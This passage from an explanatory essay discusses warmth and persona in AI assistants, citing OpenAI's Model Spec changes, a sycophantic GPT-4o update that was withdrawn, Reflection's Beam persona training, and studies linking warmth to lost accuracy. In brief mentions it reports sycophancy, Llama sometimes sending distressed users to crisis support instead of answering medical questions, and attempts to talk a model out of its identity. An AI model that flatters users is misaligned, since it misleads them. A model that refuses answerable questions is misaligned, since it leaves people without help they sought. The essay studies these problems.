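Even a company that wants a warm model can make it too warm. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that the trade-off they measured already affects real products. Later that year, users complained that its successor, GPT-5, sounded cold, so no single level of warmth would have satisfied both them and the people concerned about sycophancy.

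*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, dropped most of its style rules and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the changes were made because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, a reason that has little to do with tone.

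Two of the additions could still affect how replies sound. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new default on following social norms and a section on using past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants. A model that remembered how a user normally texts Sam would have less need for a standard apology. But deleting a style rule doesn't change what the model has already learned from examples and ratings, and Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar in practice to the old one.

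Reflection keeps its model Beam recognisably an assistant for a different reason. Earlier research had found that misaligned behaviour is more likely when a model departs from its assistant persona. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the identity of "a helpful AI assistant" as an invariant, second only to safety. Reflection trained Beam on questions about who it is, including attempts to talk it into being something else, and had a judge score the answers.

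This is a reason against a model that claims to be a 30-year-old with a cat, but a much weaker one against contractions, jokes or a blunt "no". Reflection doesn't seem to think a fixed identity requires a stiff manner, since its annotators marked replies down for sounding robotic. The evidence it cites is also correlational, and it's unclear whether casual wording alone counts as a departure from the persona.

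### One default for everyone

People who build companions and role-play characters can accept most of this and still object that one manner can't suit every user and purpose. The Echo-N1 team trained a separate companion model because it thought general assistants had neglected personal conversation. Cheng and colleagues partly agree, citing research in which people favoured more empathetic language when they wanted emotional support. The remaining disagreement is about which tone a model should use by default, and how easily it should change when someone asks for another.

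The February 2025 Spec (OpenAI, 2025) made many of its instructions "guidelines", which a user can override without mentioning them. If someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies. Under such a rule, a courteous default does little harm if the model can drop it. If training has also weakened the model's ability to adopt another manner, as it did in Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the model won't sound like a realistic pirate even when it is allowed to swear.

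Users can also choose a manner in advance. By 2025 OpenAI had published instructions for customising ChatGPT's personality. Tests by Ibrahim and colleagues give some reason to doubt that style can change without affecting substance, which they say OpenAI's instructions assume. When they put the warmth instructions in a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation), accuracy often fell, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest drops, when users stated false beliefs, were 12 points for Llama 70B and 14 for Qwen 32B.

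More precise instructions may avoid some of the loss of accuracy. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to be warm everywhere, its score on general-knowledge questions fell from 73 to 62 per cent. A prompt that asked for warmth only when the content was emotional gave the best score of the eight they tried. The effects on Llama 3.1 8B were less predictable. The general warmth prompt raised its mathematics score from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because the long instructions helped it work step by step, but halved its score on medical reasoning. A company that offers several personalities would therefore need to test each one on each model.

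The risk to accuracy is slight in a text to Sam, because the user already knows why dinner is cancelled and can easily spot a mistake in the draft. Messages that call for two tones at once are harder, such as a frightened person asking what dose of a medicine is safe. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 per cent, and it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. Their varied-tone training reduced the drop to 4 points, although it used one tone for each source of examples and never taught the model to mix tones.
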